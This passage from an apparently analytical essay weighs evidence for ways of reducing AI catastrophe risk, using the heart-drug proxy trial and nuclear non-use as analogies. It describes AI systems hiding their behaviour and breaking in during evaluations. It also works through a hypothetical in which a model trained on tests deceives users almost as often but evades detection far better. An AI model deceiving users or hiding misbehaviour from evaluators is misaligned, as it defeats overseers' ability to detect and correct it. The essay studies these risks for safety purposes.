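Investigators could ask why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue. If nobody had a reliable way to recognise the danger, better research might have prevented the break-in. If staff recognised it but were afraid of missing a deadline, the company's management or the competition it faced would be more to blame. If they had no authority to stop the test, a law could require companies to give someone that authority. Investigators who put the same questions to every company that had an incident in 2026 could count how often each answer came up. Those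 counts would be better evidence about the candidates than anything in the forecasting studies.

The count would still include only accidents that companies noticed and disclosed. It would miss any AI that hid its behaviour, which may be the most dangerous kind. Barrett and colleagues also limit their detailed analysis to a simple system with a human controller and leave out interactions between several AI agents, which were central to the Hugging Face break-in. They don't know whether the method would work for superintelligence.

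Organisations and governments may relax safeguards after a quiet period because they mistake luck for safety. If the chance of a serious accident is 20 per cent a year, there is still a 64 per cent chance of two years without one. Regular audits can give warning before an accident happens, for instance by showing that staff dismiss more alarms each month.

### When a proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

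A proxy measure is an observable stand-in for an outcome people can't observe. Nearly all evidence about AI safety consists of proxies, including test scores, incident counts and the length of a pause. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed doctors how badly a proxy can mislead.

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these can develop into a fatal irregular rhythm. Doctors expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. The trial compared such drugs with a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats had decreased when they first tried one of the drugs, so by the proxy measure the treatment had already worked for all of them.

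The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. By the final count in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild or symptomless irregular beats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase deaths.

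Training an AI to behave better on tests could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a model deceives its users in 10 per cent of tests and researchers detect 90 per cent of those cases, so they see deception in 9 per cent of tests. After new training, the model deceives users in 8 per cent of tests but hides it so well that researchers detect only 10 per cent of those cases. They now see deception in 0.8 per cent of tests and may think they have nearly solved the problem, when the model deceives users almost as often as before and is much harder to catch.

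Measures of company conduct have the same weakness. UA.News reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But a thief may need only one, so the company's security depends on how many remain and how serious they are.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes two philosophers' conflicting readings of the heart trial. Howick uses it to argue for trusting statistics over theories about how a treatment works. Holman emphasises the drug companies' financial interests and thinks the trial is not enough to show that statistics are better. Both readings are relevant to AI, since companies produce much of the evidence about their own models and often have a plausible theory of why their safeguards work.

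Rejecting all proxies would be a mistake, however. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's result to kinds of heart disease it had not covered. Similarly, if one test of honesty is misleading, another may still be sound. Researchers can check a test by deliberately training a fault into a model and seeing whether colleagues who don't know about the fault can use the test to find it. They can also compare test results with what models do in ordinary use. But doctors learned that their proxy was misleading by counting deaths, and nobody can check a proxy for extinction that way.

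### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Even a long and well-documented record may not settle why a catastrophe did not happen. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and scholars still disagree about the reason. The usual explanation is deterrence, or leaders' fear of retaliation. Tannenwald (2009), in *Explaining non-use*, criticises this view and argues that a taboo has also held leaders back. Others think the world has mostly been lucky.

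Some evidence helps to separate these explanations. A taboo can explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991, but fear of nuclear retaliation can't, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judge their use largely by whether it would be militarily effective. That counts against a strong taboo among the public, but not necessarily among the leaders who decide whether to use the weapons.

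Near misses are harder to interpret. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of an American missile attack, judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. His being on duty was lucky. But he may also have been cautious because he knew how terrible a nuclear war would be, and both deterrence and a taboo depend on that knowledge. The same event can therefore support all three explanations. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, so which explanation leaders believe matters in practice.

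If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, the dispute over which choices mattered could be worse. Alignment researchers, companies and governments could each claim to have prevented one. Sceptics could say there was never any danger, which nobody can say about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

### What to look for, and when

The observations below can't show how much any candidate lowers the chance of extinction, but they could change how the candidates rank. The dates are rough estimates that assume companies and governments begin collecting the evidence in early 2027.

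| Candidate | Observation | Result that would raise its rank | Result that would lower its rank | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | How well an unchanged method works on the next two generations of models | It fails, but a moderate increase in effort repairs it | It needs no repair, or nobody can repair it | Late 2027 |
| Company conduct | How similar companies test models, handle alarms and delay releases | They differ widely under similar pressure | They behave alike, or change only when the pressure does | Late 2027 |
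| Company conduct | What rivals do about Anthropic's delay | They change their plans to match it | They speed up, which would favour binding rules | Early 2027 |
| Government limits | Incidents in audited and unaudited areas of the same companies | They fall faster in audited areas, without rising elsewhere | They fall equally in both, with full reporting | 2029, if an audit law takes effect in 2028 |
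| Social resilience | How well essential services run in yearly drills without AI | Practice keeps recovery fast as AI use grows | Recovery gets slower despite practice | 2028 |
| All four | Why staff failed to prevent the incidents of 2026 | The candidate could have prevented many of them | The candidate could have prevented few of them | Mid-2027 |
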